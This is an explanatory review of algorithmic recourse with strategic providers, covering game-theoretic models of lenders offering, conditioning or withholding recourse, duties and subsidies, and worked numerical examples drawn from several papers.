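# Strategic providers in algorithmic recourse: how classifier owners respond to applicants and to each other

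## Recourse, and what changes when the provider has interests of its own

Algorithmic recourse means telling people rejected by an automated system which feasible changes would get them accepted. Computer scientists began to study it formally around 2018, mostly with lending in mind, and most of their work since has been on computing good advice. The provider is the organisation that owns the system, makes the decision and may give the advice. The seeker, or applicant, is the person who wants a favourable decision.

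Apple's credit card provides a working example of recourse. Goldman Sachs, which issues the card, decides who gets one. Since June 2020, some rejected applicants have received an email inviting them to join "Path to Apple Card", an optional programme that can run for four months, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants* (2020). The programme sets personal targets, such as making every payment on time or cutting card debt below a given figure. Olckers and Walsh (2026), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, quote an applicant who had four months to pay off a closed card that had gone to collections and cut card debt from over $4,000 to under $670. People who finish are invited to reapply. By January 2024, according to Apple, more than 200,000 of them had been approved.

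Not everyone gets the email. A declined applicant "might" receive an offer, in the wording of Apple's own description, if Goldman Sachs determines that the person could meet the requirements after completing the steps. What every declined applicant does get, Apple states elsewhere, is a message with an explanation. That is a different thing. An explanation might be that the applicant's debts are too high. Recourse is a figure to bring them down to, a date, and some assurance that approval will follow. (The assurance has limits here: a fall in income during the programme can still affect the application.)

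### Why everyone might have a claim to it

The best-known moral argument for recourse is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which the provider chooses who is offered it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from how people plan. Someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. If the lender refuses the loan, the rest of the plan fails too. People who have no reason to think they could repair such a failure have little reason to make long plans or to trust the institutions those plans depend on.

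On this view, recourse matters both for getting a particular decision reversed and for knowing in advance that one could set things right if something went wrong. The two authors borrow Philip Pettit's term and call recourse a "modally robust" good, meaning one that delivers its benefit across a range of situations that may never arise. The philosopher's own example is friendship, because a friend would also favour you in circumstances that have not come up. The authors conclude that systems should automatically send suggested changes to the people they refuse. Even where the easiest route is too burdensome to recommend, they think the system should show it, with a warning.

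An offer that the bank makes to only some applicants after refusing them cannot give this kind of security, because applicants don't know beforehand whether they will receive it. But this argument is about the value of recourse to applicants, so it does not settle whether a provider gains or loses by offering it.

### The standard problem

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave recourse the mathematical form that most later work uses. Write x for the applicant's features (income, debts, number of credit cards), a for a change to those features, and h for the provider's classifier, which returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The problem is then to

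minimise cost(a; x) over all feasible actions a, subject to h(x + a) = +1.

"Feasible" rules out changes that nobody can make, such as getting younger or giving back a doctorate. If the problem has a solution, the applicant's recourse cost is the least effort that gets this person accepted by this provider. If it has no solution, the applicant has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues call a list of changes that would each reverse the decision a *flipset*. In their invented example, a borrower could go from five credit cards to three or reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

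Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give a numerical example. A university admits a student when 0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × GPA/3 is at least 1. A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 scores 0.9, and would be admitted by raising either the SAT score to 1500 or the GPA to 3.6. Suppose that raising the GPA by 0.1 takes as much effort as gaining ten SAT points. Then raising the GPA takes as much effort as gaining 60 SAT points, while the SAT route requires 300, so the student should work on grades. (The paper miscalculates the effort for the grades route as 600 and so recommends retaking the SAT.) The example also shows how much the recommendation depends on the cost function, which differs from person to person and which the provider usually has to guess.

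This rests on two assumptions. The first is that h stays fixed. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome "from a fixed model", which is a sensible starting point for auditing a model before it is deployed. But real classifiers change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who spends a year retaking classes to reach the grade cut-off for a computer science major, but the cut-off rises in the meantime. The owner can change too. Apple (2026) announced in January that Chase will take over from Goldman Sachs as issuer of the card in about 24 months.

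The other assumption is that someone solves the problem for every applicant who asks and gives them the answer. Olckers and Walsh point out that the computer science literature assumes recourse is provided and studies what form valid advice should take. In the case of Path to Apple Card, that leaves out Goldman Sachs's decision about whom to invite.

### Applicants who respond, and owners who expect it

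The neighbouring field of strategic classification has always treated the classifier's owner as active. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number in admissions, it would soon be admitting children whose parents had bought books just to get them in and left them unread.

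The model is a game between Jury, who owns the classifier, and Contestant, who faces it. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant sees it and may change features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected Contestant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that secures acceptance if it costs less than 2. Jury knows this when choosing the rule, and wants the final decisions to match what people deserved on their *original* features.

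To see how Jury uses that knowledge, suppose it is a lender that wants to accept people whose honest score is above 600. Anyone can inflate their score at a cost of 1 for every 20 points, and acceptance is worth 2, so applicants will add up to just under 40 points if that gets them accepted. If the lender sets its acceptance threshold, the lowest score it accepts, at 600, everyone with an honest score above 560 gets in. If it sets the threshold at 640, only people above 600 do. The higher threshold restores the lender's accuracy, but someone with an honest score of 610, who deserved the loan anyway, now has to add 30 points at a cost of 1.5 to get it.

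Contestant, the applicant in strategic classification, faces almost the same problem as an applicant seeking recourse. Both look for the lowest-cost change that flips the decision, but Contestant also considers whether a positive decision is worth that cost. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2019) defines a classifier's "individual burden" as the minimum cost of getting a positive decision, which is the same as recourse cost. The two fields differ mainly in what they let the classifier's owner do and in how they interpret applicants' changes.

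Suppose two borrowers each want a higher credit score. One pays off an overdue loan, which leaves more income for the next repayment. The other opens a few new credit lines because scoring formulas reward it, a practice that Milli and colleagues describe as routine even among creditworthy Americans. Both scores go up, but only the first borrower has become more likely to repay. Paying off the loan is *improvement*, a change in true qualification, while opening the credit lines is *manipulation*, which changes only what the provider sees.

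*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a change in a person's features as improvement if it would make the true outcome better, and as gaming if it would make only the prediction better. Telling the two apart requires knowing what causes the outcome, which a correlation in past data doesn't establish. In the paper's hiring example, software engineers who contribute to open-source projects tend to be more skilled. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may simply contribute more, and rewarding contributions produces better engineers only in the first case. The paper proves that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement is as hard as working out the causal structure behind the features.

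The condition h(x + a) = +1 does not guarantee that a recommendation improves the person who follows it, though recourse research usually assumes that it does. The easiest feasible action may be the credit-line trick, and a provider that expects to lose money on applicants who use it has a reason not to disclose it. Hardt and colleagues go to the opposite extreme. They score Jury against people's original features, so it gets no credit for anyone who improves. Manipulation is also not always the applicant's fault. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention African-American job-seekers who change their names so that employers will take their CVs seriously, and suggest that this may be justified when the classifier is plainly unfair.

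### Three terms from game theory

A small example introduces the vocabulary. A lender chooses between a low bar and a high bar, and an applicant decides whether to pay down some debt. The loan is worth 5 to the applicant, and paying down the debt costs 2. The lender earns 4 on the loan if the applicant has paid down the debt and 1 otherwise. The high bar involves a check that costs the lender 1, and the applicant passes it only if the debt has been paid down.

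| | Applicant does nothing | Applicant pays down debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low bar** | lender 1, applicant 5 | lender 4, applicant 3 |
| **High bar** | lender −1, applicant 0 | lender 3, applicant 3 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. The applicant's best response is to do nothing when the bar is low (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) and to act when it is high (3 rather than 0).

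A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If the lender and the applicant choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for the lender to set a low bar and the applicant to do nothing. A low bar saves the lender the cost of the check whatever the applicant does, so the applicant expects one.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when one player commits first, anticipating the others' best responses. If the lender can publicly bind itself to the high bar, the applicant pays down the debt, and the lender gets 3 instead of 1 while the applicant gets 3 instead of 5. This works only if the commitment is credible, because an applicant who expected the lender to relent would not pay down the debt.

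Hardt and colleagues look for a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the classifier's owner moves first, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes this as the common formulation. It assumes that applicants play exact best responses, which Milli and colleagues, who also use it, concede is unlikely in practice.

### What the provider gets to choose

A strategic provider decides several things that the standard problem takes as given. The most basic is whether to offer recourse at all. In Olckers and Walsh's model, the provider is free to accept an applicant, reject them or offer them recourse.

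If the provider does make an offer, it also has to decide how much to ask of the applicant. In the standard problem, the advice is always the easiest change that reaches the decision boundary. A provider with its own interests might ask for more or less than that. Path to Apple Card seems to have its own criteria, since someone who misses the 14-day window for reapplying may face Goldman Sachs's standard criteria "instead of" the programme's requirements.

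A provider also has to decide how much to reveal about its classifier. American law requires a lender to give the principal reason for refusing credit, but, as Ustun and colleagues note, such notices may contain nothing that a person can act on. A provider could disclose much more than a reason without revealing the full classifier. A common argument for secrecy in credit scoring is that applicants would game a rule they knew. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy can last, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a good deal about the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the usual assumption that applicants know the rule exactly and has them estimate it from examples instead.

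Finally, the provider sets the acceptance threshold, which affects how much applicants must change to be accepted and can leave some with no recourse. Suppose a rule has ten yes-or-no criteria, one of which nobody can change. A person who fails that one can still qualify if the provider requires nine, but has no recourse if it requires all ten. Ustun and colleagues list the choice of threshold among the ordinary modelling decisions that can take recourse away.

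### Seekers and rivals

A provider makes these choices with its applicants in mind, but it may also have competitors. A lender that requires card debt under $670 could lose the applicant to one that accepts $1,000. The first lender's best response then depends on the other lender's rule as well as on what applicants will do.

A provider's relationships with its applicants and with rival providers call for different equilibrium concepts. A provider that publishes its rule in advance is a natural Stackelberg leader in relation to its applicants. Two banks of similar standing often have no obvious leader, so Nash equilibrium is the more natural choice between them. A model of competing providers may need both concepts at once, with each provider leading its own applicants while best responding to its rivals.

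Applicants are also affected, because advice from different providers can conflict. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails to find a job and asks the hiring committees what to do. The research universities recommend publishing more, while the small liberal arts colleges recommend building a teaching record and not publishing any more. Each piece of advice may be correct for the committee that gave it, but following one rules out following the other.

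Little of the recourse literature considers several providers with interests of their own. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, observe that existing research mostly considers one seeker and one provider, with some more recent work on many seekers who face a single provider. Their own model has many seekers and many providers, and each seeker has a separate recourse cost for each provider. However, a central planner matches seekers to providers, and they assume in a footnote that providers have no ulterior preferences affecting the matching. In strategic classification the owner does have preferences, but it publishes a rule and leaves applicants to work out their own response. Results about rival owners from that field therefore concern thresholds and incentives, and applying them to recourse requires further argument.

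## When offering recourse pays the provider

In 2023, Olckers and Walsh first asked whether a lender that cared only about its own profit would ever offer recourse, and if so, to whom. In their model, recourse was purely a test that helped the lender sort good applicants from bad ones without changing any of them. In the September 2026 version of the paper, completing recourse also makes an applicant a better customer, though only some applicants benefit from this.

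### The model

Applicants are either profitable (type H), bringing the provider a gain of a_H, or unprofitable (type L), bringing a loss of a_L. Applicants know their own type, but the provider doesn't. It sees a signal, such as a credit score, and works out the posterior p, the probability that the applicant is profitable given that signal. It can then accept, reject, or offer recourse with a requirement r, a number representing how much it asks of the applicant, such as the size of a debt reduction. The provider accepts applicants who meet the requirement, and the rest get nothing.

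Acceptance is worth v to an applicant. Meeting the requirement costs K_H(r) or K_L(r), depending on type, plus a personal cost that varies from one applicant to the next and can fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum ε̄ with equal likelihood. Applicants learn their personal cost after seeing the offer and go ahead if the total is no more than v. A type-H applicant therefore completes recourse with probability

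q_H(r) = (v − K_H(r)) / ε̄,

or 0 or 1 if the formula falls outside that range, and the same goes for type L. The model assumes that a given requirement never costs profitable applicants more than unprofitable ones, so they are at least as likely to complete it. Everyone who completes it becomes worth δr more to the provider, where δ measures how productive recourse is.

| Action | Provider's expected payoff |
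|---|---|
| Accept | p·a_H − (1 − p)·a_L |
| Reject | 0 |
| Offer recourse | p·q_H(r)·(a_H + δr) + (1 − p)·q_L(r)·(δr − a_L) |

A provider that offers recourse instead of accepting the applicant may lose a profitable customer who finds the requirement too much trouble, but it avoids some unprofitable customers and earns an extra δr on everyone who completes the requirement. The provider commits in advance to a rule that fixes its action for every value of p, and applicants respond to the offer they get, so the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the provider as leader.

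### When outright rejection disappears

Without recourse, the provider accepts anyone whose p is at least a_L/(a_H + a_L), which we call the old cutoff. Could offering recourse benefit the provider so much that it never rejects anyone without offering it?

For any given requirement, the provider's payoff from recourse is linear in p and never negative at p = 1. If it is also nonnegative at p = 0, where the applicant is certain to be unprofitable, then offering recourse is at least as good for the provider as rejection at every p. The payoff at p = 0 is q_L(r)·(δr − a_L), which leaves two possibilities.

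The paper proves that rejection disappears if and only if at least one of two conditions holds. The first is *compensation*, where some feasible requirement is so productive that δr covers the whole loss a_L, and the provider no longer minds which type completes it. The second is *screening*, where some feasible requirement costs unprofitable applicants at least v, so none of them completes it.

Compensation gives an unprofitable applicant a real route to acceptance, while screening gives the same applicant an offer that is never worth taking up. A provider that screens could therefore truthfully announce that it offers recourse to everyone while giving many applicants no chance of acceptance. This would give applicants far less security than Venkatasubramanian and Alfano had in mind.

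### The threshold rule

Olckers and Walsh then rule out both conditions. They also assume that a provider that is sure an applicant is profitable prefers to accept straight away, because the risk of losing the customer outweighs the productivity gain. The best rule then has two cutoffs. The provider rejects applicants below the lower cutoff, offers recourse to those between the two, and accepts those above the upper cutoff.

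The old cutoff always lies strictly between the new ones. To see why, take an applicant exactly at the old cutoff. Accepting and rejecting both pay zero there, because the expected gain p·a_H just equals the expected loss (1 − p)·a_L. Write m for that common amount. The payoff from recourse becomes

m·(q_H(r) − q_L(r)) + δr × (probability that the applicant completes).

The first term is the benefit of selection, which is never negative because profitable applicants are at least as likely as unprofitable ones to complete recourse. The second is the productivity gain, which is always positive. So at the old cutoff, offering recourse is better for the provider than accepting or rejecting, and this must also hold for some distance on either side. Recourse therefore replaces rejection just below the old cutoff and acceptance just above it.

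If completing recourse improved nobody, the second term would be zero. An offer at the old cutoff would then pay only if profitable applicants were strictly more likely than unprofitable ones to complete recourse, because its only value to the provider would be as a test that separates the two types.

In the paper's worked example, a profitable applicant earns the provider 1 and an unprofitable one costs it 1.5. Acceptance is worth 5 to the applicant. Each unit of requirement costs profitable applicants 1 and unprofitable ones 1.2, and the personal cost can be up to 10. The requirement can range from 0.5 to 2.8, and δ is 0.15. Compensation would take a requirement of 10, and complete screening would take about 4.17. Both are above the 2.8 maximum, so neither is feasible.

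| Posterior p | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.362 | Reject | Reject |
| 0.362 to 0.6 | Reject | Offer recourse |
| 0.6 to 0.661 | Accept | Offer recourse |
| 0.661 and above | Accept | Accept |

The provider sets the strictest requirement for the applicants it trusts least. At the lower cutoff, it sets the requirement at the maximum of 2.8 and would go higher if it could. The requirement stays at 2.8 until p reaches about 0.586, then falls to about 2.18 at the upper cutoff. A strict requirement helps the provider mainly by deterring unprofitable applicants, and there are fewer of them as p rises.

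Better prediction tends to reduce the number of offers, since offers go only to people in the middle of the scale. In the 2023 version of the paper, Olckers and Walsh illustrated this with a dataset of German loan applications. They kept the rule fixed and made the predictions progressively more certain, moving them towards 0 or 1. The number of offers fell from 94 to 59 and then to 31.

### Who gains and who loses

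Applicants between the lower cutoff and the old one gain, because they previously had no chance of acceptance and now have one. Applicants between the old cutoff and the upper one lose, because the provider would have accepted them unconditionally and now accepts them only if they complete the recourse.

The paper plots the size of these effects, which can also be calculated from its formulas. At p = 0.6 the provider sets a requirement of about 2.69, which an applicant has a 21% probability of completing. The provider's expected payoff rises from 0 to about 0.117, with 0.032 from selection and 0.085 from productivity, while the applicant's expected payoff falls from 5 to about 0.22. An applicant just below 0.6 gets almost the same offer, but their expected payoff rises from 0 to about 0.22. For applicants spread evenly over all values of p, total losses are more than six times total gains.

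The example is harsh, though, because the personal cost averages 5, exactly the value of acceptance, so half of all applicants would give up even if the requirement itself added no further cost. A smaller personal cost would make each loss smaller, but it would also raise the upper cutoff, so more people would have to complete recourse. Throughout the model, applicants just above the old cutoff lose.

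These losses are easy to miss in practice. Studies of recourse usually start with the people an algorithm has rejected, but in the model, the people harmed are rejected only because recourse is offered. Apple's figure of more than 200,000 approvals through Path to Apple Card has the same limitation. It would include any customers Goldman Sachs would have accepted outright if the programme had not existed.

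The plausibility of this harm depends on the provider's commitment to reject anyone who doesn't complete recourse, which the paper's appendix shows can be hard to keep. It is always in the provider's interest to accept people who complete recourse, but it may not be to reject the others, because near the upper cutoff most of them are good customers whose personal cost of completing it was high. In the worked example, at p = 0.65, accepting an applicant who had ignored the offer would earn the provider about 0.09. From roughly p = 0.616 upwards, the provider would do better to accept such applicants, and applicants who expected this would have no reason to complete recourse.

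So the threat is weakest for most of the people it harms. A large lender with an automated process and a reputation to protect may still be able to stick to its rule. It could also treat an application as closed if the applicant doesn't complete the offered recourse, which would remove the temptation to break the rule.

### When recourse becomes more productive

Suppose a debt-reduction programme gets better at producing reliable borrowers, so that δ rises. The provider now earns more from everyone who completes it, and offers recourse to more people. In the worked example, raising δ from 0.15 to 0.2 moves the lower cutoff from 0.362 to about 0.310, so some people the provider used to reject now get an offer. The upper cutoff moves from 0.661 to about 0.677, so some people it used to accept are now required to complete the programme.

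One might at least expect the terms to improve for people who already had an offer. They may not. A stricter requirement drives away profitable applicants, which hurts the provider, and unprofitable ones, which helps it. Raising δ makes the requirement stricter when the first effect is larger at the margin:

p·a_H·K_H′(r) > (1 − p)·a_L·K_L′(r),

where K′ is the extra cost of a slightly higher requirement. In that situation screening alone gives the provider no reason to be strict. It asks a lot only because a higher requirement makes each completer more valuable, and a higher δ strengthens that motive. When the inequality goes the other way, the provider is being strict to keep unprofitable applicants out, at the price of fewer completions. A higher δ makes each lost completion more expensive, so it relaxes the requirement.

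In the example, raising δ from 0.15 to 0.2 lowers the requirement for applicants below p = 0.643 and raises it for those above. The requirement falls from 2.69 to 2.59 at p = 0.6 and rises from 2.27 to 2.29 at p = 0.65. That small rise matters far less than the wider recourse region, which moves an applicant at p = 0.67 from certain acceptance to a conditional offer.

More effective recourse does not necessarily help applicants as a group. The provider decides how to use the improvement, and applicants' effort lowers its payoff only when that effort makes customers leave.

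### A duty to offer recourse

A provider that offers recourse only when it is profitable will leave some people out. An obvious remedy is to make recourse compulsory, but existing law mostly doesn't. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that when American lenders give their reasons for refusing credit, they don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that standard methods for identifying the most important features often highlight ones that the applicant can't change or that wouldn't alter the decision if changed, and calls the result "reasons without recourse".

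The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further on procedure. Guillem Izquierdo's *Los derechos del consumidor* lists its three safeguards for people whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically: a clear explanation, a chance to give their point of view, and a review of the decision. None requires the lender to promise a loan to an applicant who meets a stated condition.

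Olckers and Walsh leave mandatory recourse to future work, but their example can serve as a first test of it. The calculations in the rest of this discussion are not in their paper. These calculations use the paper's formulas and add only the requirement that the provider offer recourse to anyone it doesn't accept.

Take an applicant at p = 0.2, whom the provider would otherwise reject. Forced to make an offer, it chooses the strictest feasible requirement, 2.8. A profitable applicant completes this with probability 0.22 and an unprofitable one with probability 0.164. The provider's expected payoff is

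0.2 × 0.22 × 1.42 + 0.8 × 0.164 × (−1.08) ≈ −0.079.

Under the paper's assumptions, an applicant's expected gain from an offer is (v − cost of the requirement)²/(2ε̄). This is 0.242 for a profitable applicant and 0.134 for an unprofitable one, or about 0.156 on average at p = 0.2. The duty therefore costs the provider 0.079 per applicant and gives the applicant an expected gain of about 0.156.

A regulator might think 2.8 too demanding and cap the requirement. The provider would always set it right at the cap for this applicant.

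| Cap on the requirement | Chance of completing | Provider's payoff | Applicant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (no effective cap) | 17.5% | −0.079 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 26.8% | −0.172 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 38.4% | −0.318 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | −0.405 | 0.977 |

Lowering the cap from 2.8 to 1 makes the applicant's gain almost five times as large and the provider's loss four times as large. The provider loses money because recourse barely separates profitable applicants from unprofitable ones at p = 0.2. Only 20% of these applicants are profitable to begin with, and only 25% of those who complete the strictest requirement are.

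The last two columns add up to a net gain from the duty, but this result depends on valuing acceptance at 5 for the applicant and at most about 1.4 for the provider, as the example does. Even with these values, the provider loses more than the applicant gains when the requirement is 2.8 and the applicant is among the weakest, with p below about 0.07.

A duty and a cap are also effective only together. If the regulator imposes a duty but lets providers make the requirement as strict as they like, the provider would set it at about 4.17 for the applicant at p = 0.2, the point at which unprofitable applicants give up. The provider would willingly make this offer without a duty. The applicant's chance of completing would be 1.7% and the expected gain about 0.007, so the duty would achieve almost nothing.

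Suppose the regulator caps the requirement at 2 but leaves providers free to reject. The lower cutoff rises from 0.362 to 0.444, and everyone between those values loses an offer they would have had without the cap. A cap of 1 raises the lower cutoff to 0.527. Its one benefit is that the upper cutoff falls from 0.661 to 0.646, so a few applicants regain outright acceptance.

The duty to offer recourse does not by itself help the people whom recourse harms, because applicants between 0.6 and 0.661 already have offers. They need a rule against imposing conditions on people whom the provider would otherwise have accepted. To enforce that rule, a regulator would have to know where the provider would have set its cutoff without recourse. The regulator can't observe that cutoff, and the provider has no reason to reveal it.

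A third party can also subsidize recourse, but whether this is a good idea depends on why the provider was withholding it. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) finds that providers offer recourse more often when a third party covers part of the applicant's recourse cost. In its model, the alternative to recourse is misreporting, and the subsidy makes applicants less likely to misreport. A subsidy can have the opposite effect when the provider uses the requirement to sort applicants. In Olckers and Walsh's example, halving the cost of meeting any requirement makes it easier for both types to meet, but also brings their completion rates closer together. The lower cutoff rises from 0.362 to 0.412, and fewer people get offers.

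### How providers might respond to a duty

All these figures assume that the provider obeys the duty and changes nothing else. Olckers and Walsh suggest that firms might instead adjust their classifiers, tighten their initial screening or shift costs elsewhere. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) work out one such response. Their provider wants only to make as few wrong decisions as possible, and it must give rejected applicants the standard lowest-cost advice.

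If this provider doesn't change its classifier, its predictions become less accurate. The boundary of an accurate classifier is where success and failure are equally likely, so the advice moves people from a region where the provider was fairly sure they would fail to one where it can only guess. In a simulated example in which everyone follows the advice and truly improves, the error rate rises from about 10% to about 31%.

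A provider that expects this can move the boundary. Suppose applicants take up recourse whenever they are within a distance D of acceptance. If the provider makes its rule stricter by D, the same people get loans as before, but some who would have got them immediately have to act on recourse first. The provider benefits if this makes them safer borrowers. If it only changes how they look on paper, the provider's error rate is the same as without recourse, and the applicants' effort is wasted.

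Olckers and Walsh find the same kind of harm, but their provider imposes requirements on good applicants because it wants to, whereas here the duty itself gives it a reason to do so. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial enough for broad adoption. That seems too strong a conclusion about applicants' welfare, since they measure the accuracy of decisions. A person who gets a loan after a 50–50 decision may well prefer that to certain rejection, although a default would hurt the borrower too.

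The closest model to a full game between a regulator, firms and the public concerns explanations rather than recourse. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models a regulator that sets how much two competing firms must explain about their AI systems' decisions. Each firm then chooses its quality and price. Requiring full explanations can leave both firms and consumers worse off, and a rule that lets firms opt out sometimes does as well as a compulsory one, partly because firms that explain different amounts can avoid a price war. These results don't carry over directly to recourse, because every consumer in the model buys from one of the firms and nobody is rejected.

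### One provider, and applicants who don't talk

Olckers and Walsh's 2026 model has a single provider, so an applicant who is offered recourse must complete it or get nothing. If there were a second lender, an applicant at p = 0.63 might take an unconditional loan there instead. In a simple two-provider game in the 2023 version, competition led providers to accept some applicants outright instead of offering them recourse, but that version left out any improvement from recourse. The 2026 paper leaves open how competition would affect the richer model.

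In the model, each offer also affects only the applicant who receives it, so the provider can decide each case separately. In practice, offers can end up on internet forums, where other applicants can learn from them what an acceptable application looks like. Chen and colleagues show that this alone can make a provider withhold an offer it would otherwise have made.

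## Withholding recourse to prevent imitation

Applicants who see someone else's recourse recommendation can copy its figures onto their own forms without making the recommended changes. Chen and colleagues point to the graduate admissions site GradCafe and the loan platform LendingClub as places where applicants can see one another's details. A provider may therefore withhold a recommendation even when offering it would be profitable on its own.

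### Timing and choices

The model has four steps.

1. The provider trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible. Applicants never see it, and it doesn't change afterwards.
2. Rejected applicants ask for recourse. The provider works out the lowest-cost route to acceptance for each of them, then decides who gets to hear about theirs.
3. Each accepted applicant's profile becomes public with probability p, and so does each profile that the provider has recommended.
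4. Rejected applicants look at the public profiles and decide what to do.

Recommended profiles are especially useful to copy because they are close to the decision boundary, so a rejected applicant can match one with only a small lie.

Every applicant values acceptance at 1. An applicant who is offered recourse can improve, at their recourse cost, or copy whichever public profile is easiest for them to fake, at a manipulation cost. They choose the option with the lower cost if that cost is less than 1, and otherwise do nothing. An applicant who is not offered recourse can only copy or do nothing. Copying always works because the provider sees only what applicants report.

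The provider maximises true positives minus false positives, that is, accepted applicants who repay minus those who default. An accepted applicant who repays with probability q therefore adds 2q − 1 on average. Improvement raises q to the level of the recommended profile, while copying leaves it unchanged. A reasonably accurate classifier rejects people whose q is below one half, so on average each copier lowers the provider's total and each improver raises it. The provider takes these effects into account when choosing its offers, which makes it a Stackelberg leader.

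The provider may gain little from each improver because it always recommends the easiest route, which normally ends right at the boundary. There, as in Fokkema and colleagues' analysis, q is about one half, so the gain 2q − 1 is close to zero and a little copying outweighs it. Improvement is worth more when people can change only in large steps, such as closing a whole account, and so end up well past the boundary. A provider that could ask for more than the minimum, like the one in Olckers and Walsh's model, would have more reason to offer recourse.

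### Whom to tell

An invented example shows how the offers interact. Ana, Ben and Cara have been rejected, and their probabilities of repaying are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Recourse would raise Ana's or Ben's probability to 0.7, and if they knew how to improve, both would do so rather than copy. Cara finds improvement too difficult and will copy any public profile. Each recommendation becomes public with probability 0.7, and the profiles of accepted applicants are too different from theirs to copy.

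| Who gets an offer | Gain from improvement | Expected loss from copying | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| Ana and Ben | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The provider loses money if it makes an offer to Ana alone, because Ben and Cara will both copy her profile if it leaks. If the provider also makes Ben an offer, the two offers together are profitable, because Ben now improves instead of copying. The provider makes Cara no offer, because she wouldn't follow the recommendation and would have one more profile to copy.

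The provider therefore can't judge offers one at a time, and with 30 rejected applicants there are more than a billion combinations. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, which is to pick exactly k sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. Each set represents a recommendation, and its members are the applicants who would copy it. A provider that must make k offers and wants as few copiers as possible has to solve the same problem.

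The paper also states that the provider's utility is *submodular*, so that standard techniques can find a nearly optimal set of offers. A submodular function has diminishing returns, meaning that each item adds less when the set is already large. Copying follows this pattern, since Cara copies with probability 0.7 after one offer, 0.91 after two and 0.973 after three. But the proof covers only the expected number of applicants who have an easy profile to copy, which the provider wants to keep low. The provider's utility can follow the opposite pattern. In the table, an offer to Ben changes the total by −0.16 if Ana has no offer and by +0.55 if she has one. The best-known guarantee for submodular functions, that adding the best item at each step gets reasonably close to the maximum, therefore doesn't apply to the provider's whole problem. Chen and colleagues choose the offers by local search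 in their experiments.

### What withholding costs applicants

The paper measures the harm to applicants as a *social cost*. For each rejected applicant, it subtracts the cost of the recourse that a non-strategic provider would have recommended from the cost of genuinely reaching the easiest public profile, then adds up these differences. If a lender accepts scores from 600 upwards but the lowest public score is 620, every rejected applicant who aims for 620 gains 20 points more than they need.

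This measure leaves out a good deal. It ignores what copiers spend on faking, and it counts the extra cost of improvement even for people who give up. It also ignores the value of getting accepted. On the model's own payoffs, no applicant loses when another profile becomes public, because the classifier stays the same and the profile only adds an option. Withholding benefits the provider at the expense of applicants, some of whom would have cheated. (A copier who gets a loan and then defaults may regret it, but the model doesn't count that.)

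Chen and colleagues also define two gaps between groups, one in social cost and the other in *recourse rate*, the share of a group's rejected members who choose to improve. Social cost is a total, not an average. In the one-dimensional case used for the proofs, each point of improvement has the same cost for both groups, so the gap in social cost depends on how many more people the provider rejects from one group than from the other, and is zero when those numbers are equal.

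### The experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the model on three standard datasets. Law School is used to predict who passes the bar exam at the first attempt, Adult Income to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit to predict who avoids default. They compared white and non-white students in the first, men and women in the second, and younger and older borrowers in the third. Each of 100 runs used a new sample of applicants and random weights for how hard each feature was to change or fake. Profiles became public with probability 0.7, and other values gave similar results.

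As the provider made offers to a larger share of rejected applicants, a smaller share of them generally improved and a larger share copied. This happened at every level of subsidy, and the results were similar for a second type of classifier. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the direction of the effect is easier to rely on than its size.

The random costs limit what the experiments can establish about real lenders, because the datasets provide realistic applicants but no information about how hard it is to lie. Applicants have little room to misreport card balances that a lender gets from a credit bureau, but they may easily inflate an income that nobody checks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bank might restrict recourse to people whose features are hard to manipulate. If most of the features that matter are hard to manipulate, imitation gives the bank little reason to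 withhold recourse.

They conclude that withholding falls disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. Nothing in their experiments suggests that each step of improvement took more effort for one group than for another, so the gaps would come mainly from how many people in each group were rejected, how far those people were from acceptance, and which of them got offers.

### Paying part of the cost

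As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a subsidy α, which reduces an applicant's recourse cost from c to (1 − α)c and leaves the cost of copying unchanged. They prove that a larger subsidy leads more people to choose recourse, lowers the social cost and narrows the gap in social cost between groups. Under further assumptions about the two cost functions, it also raises the provider's utility.

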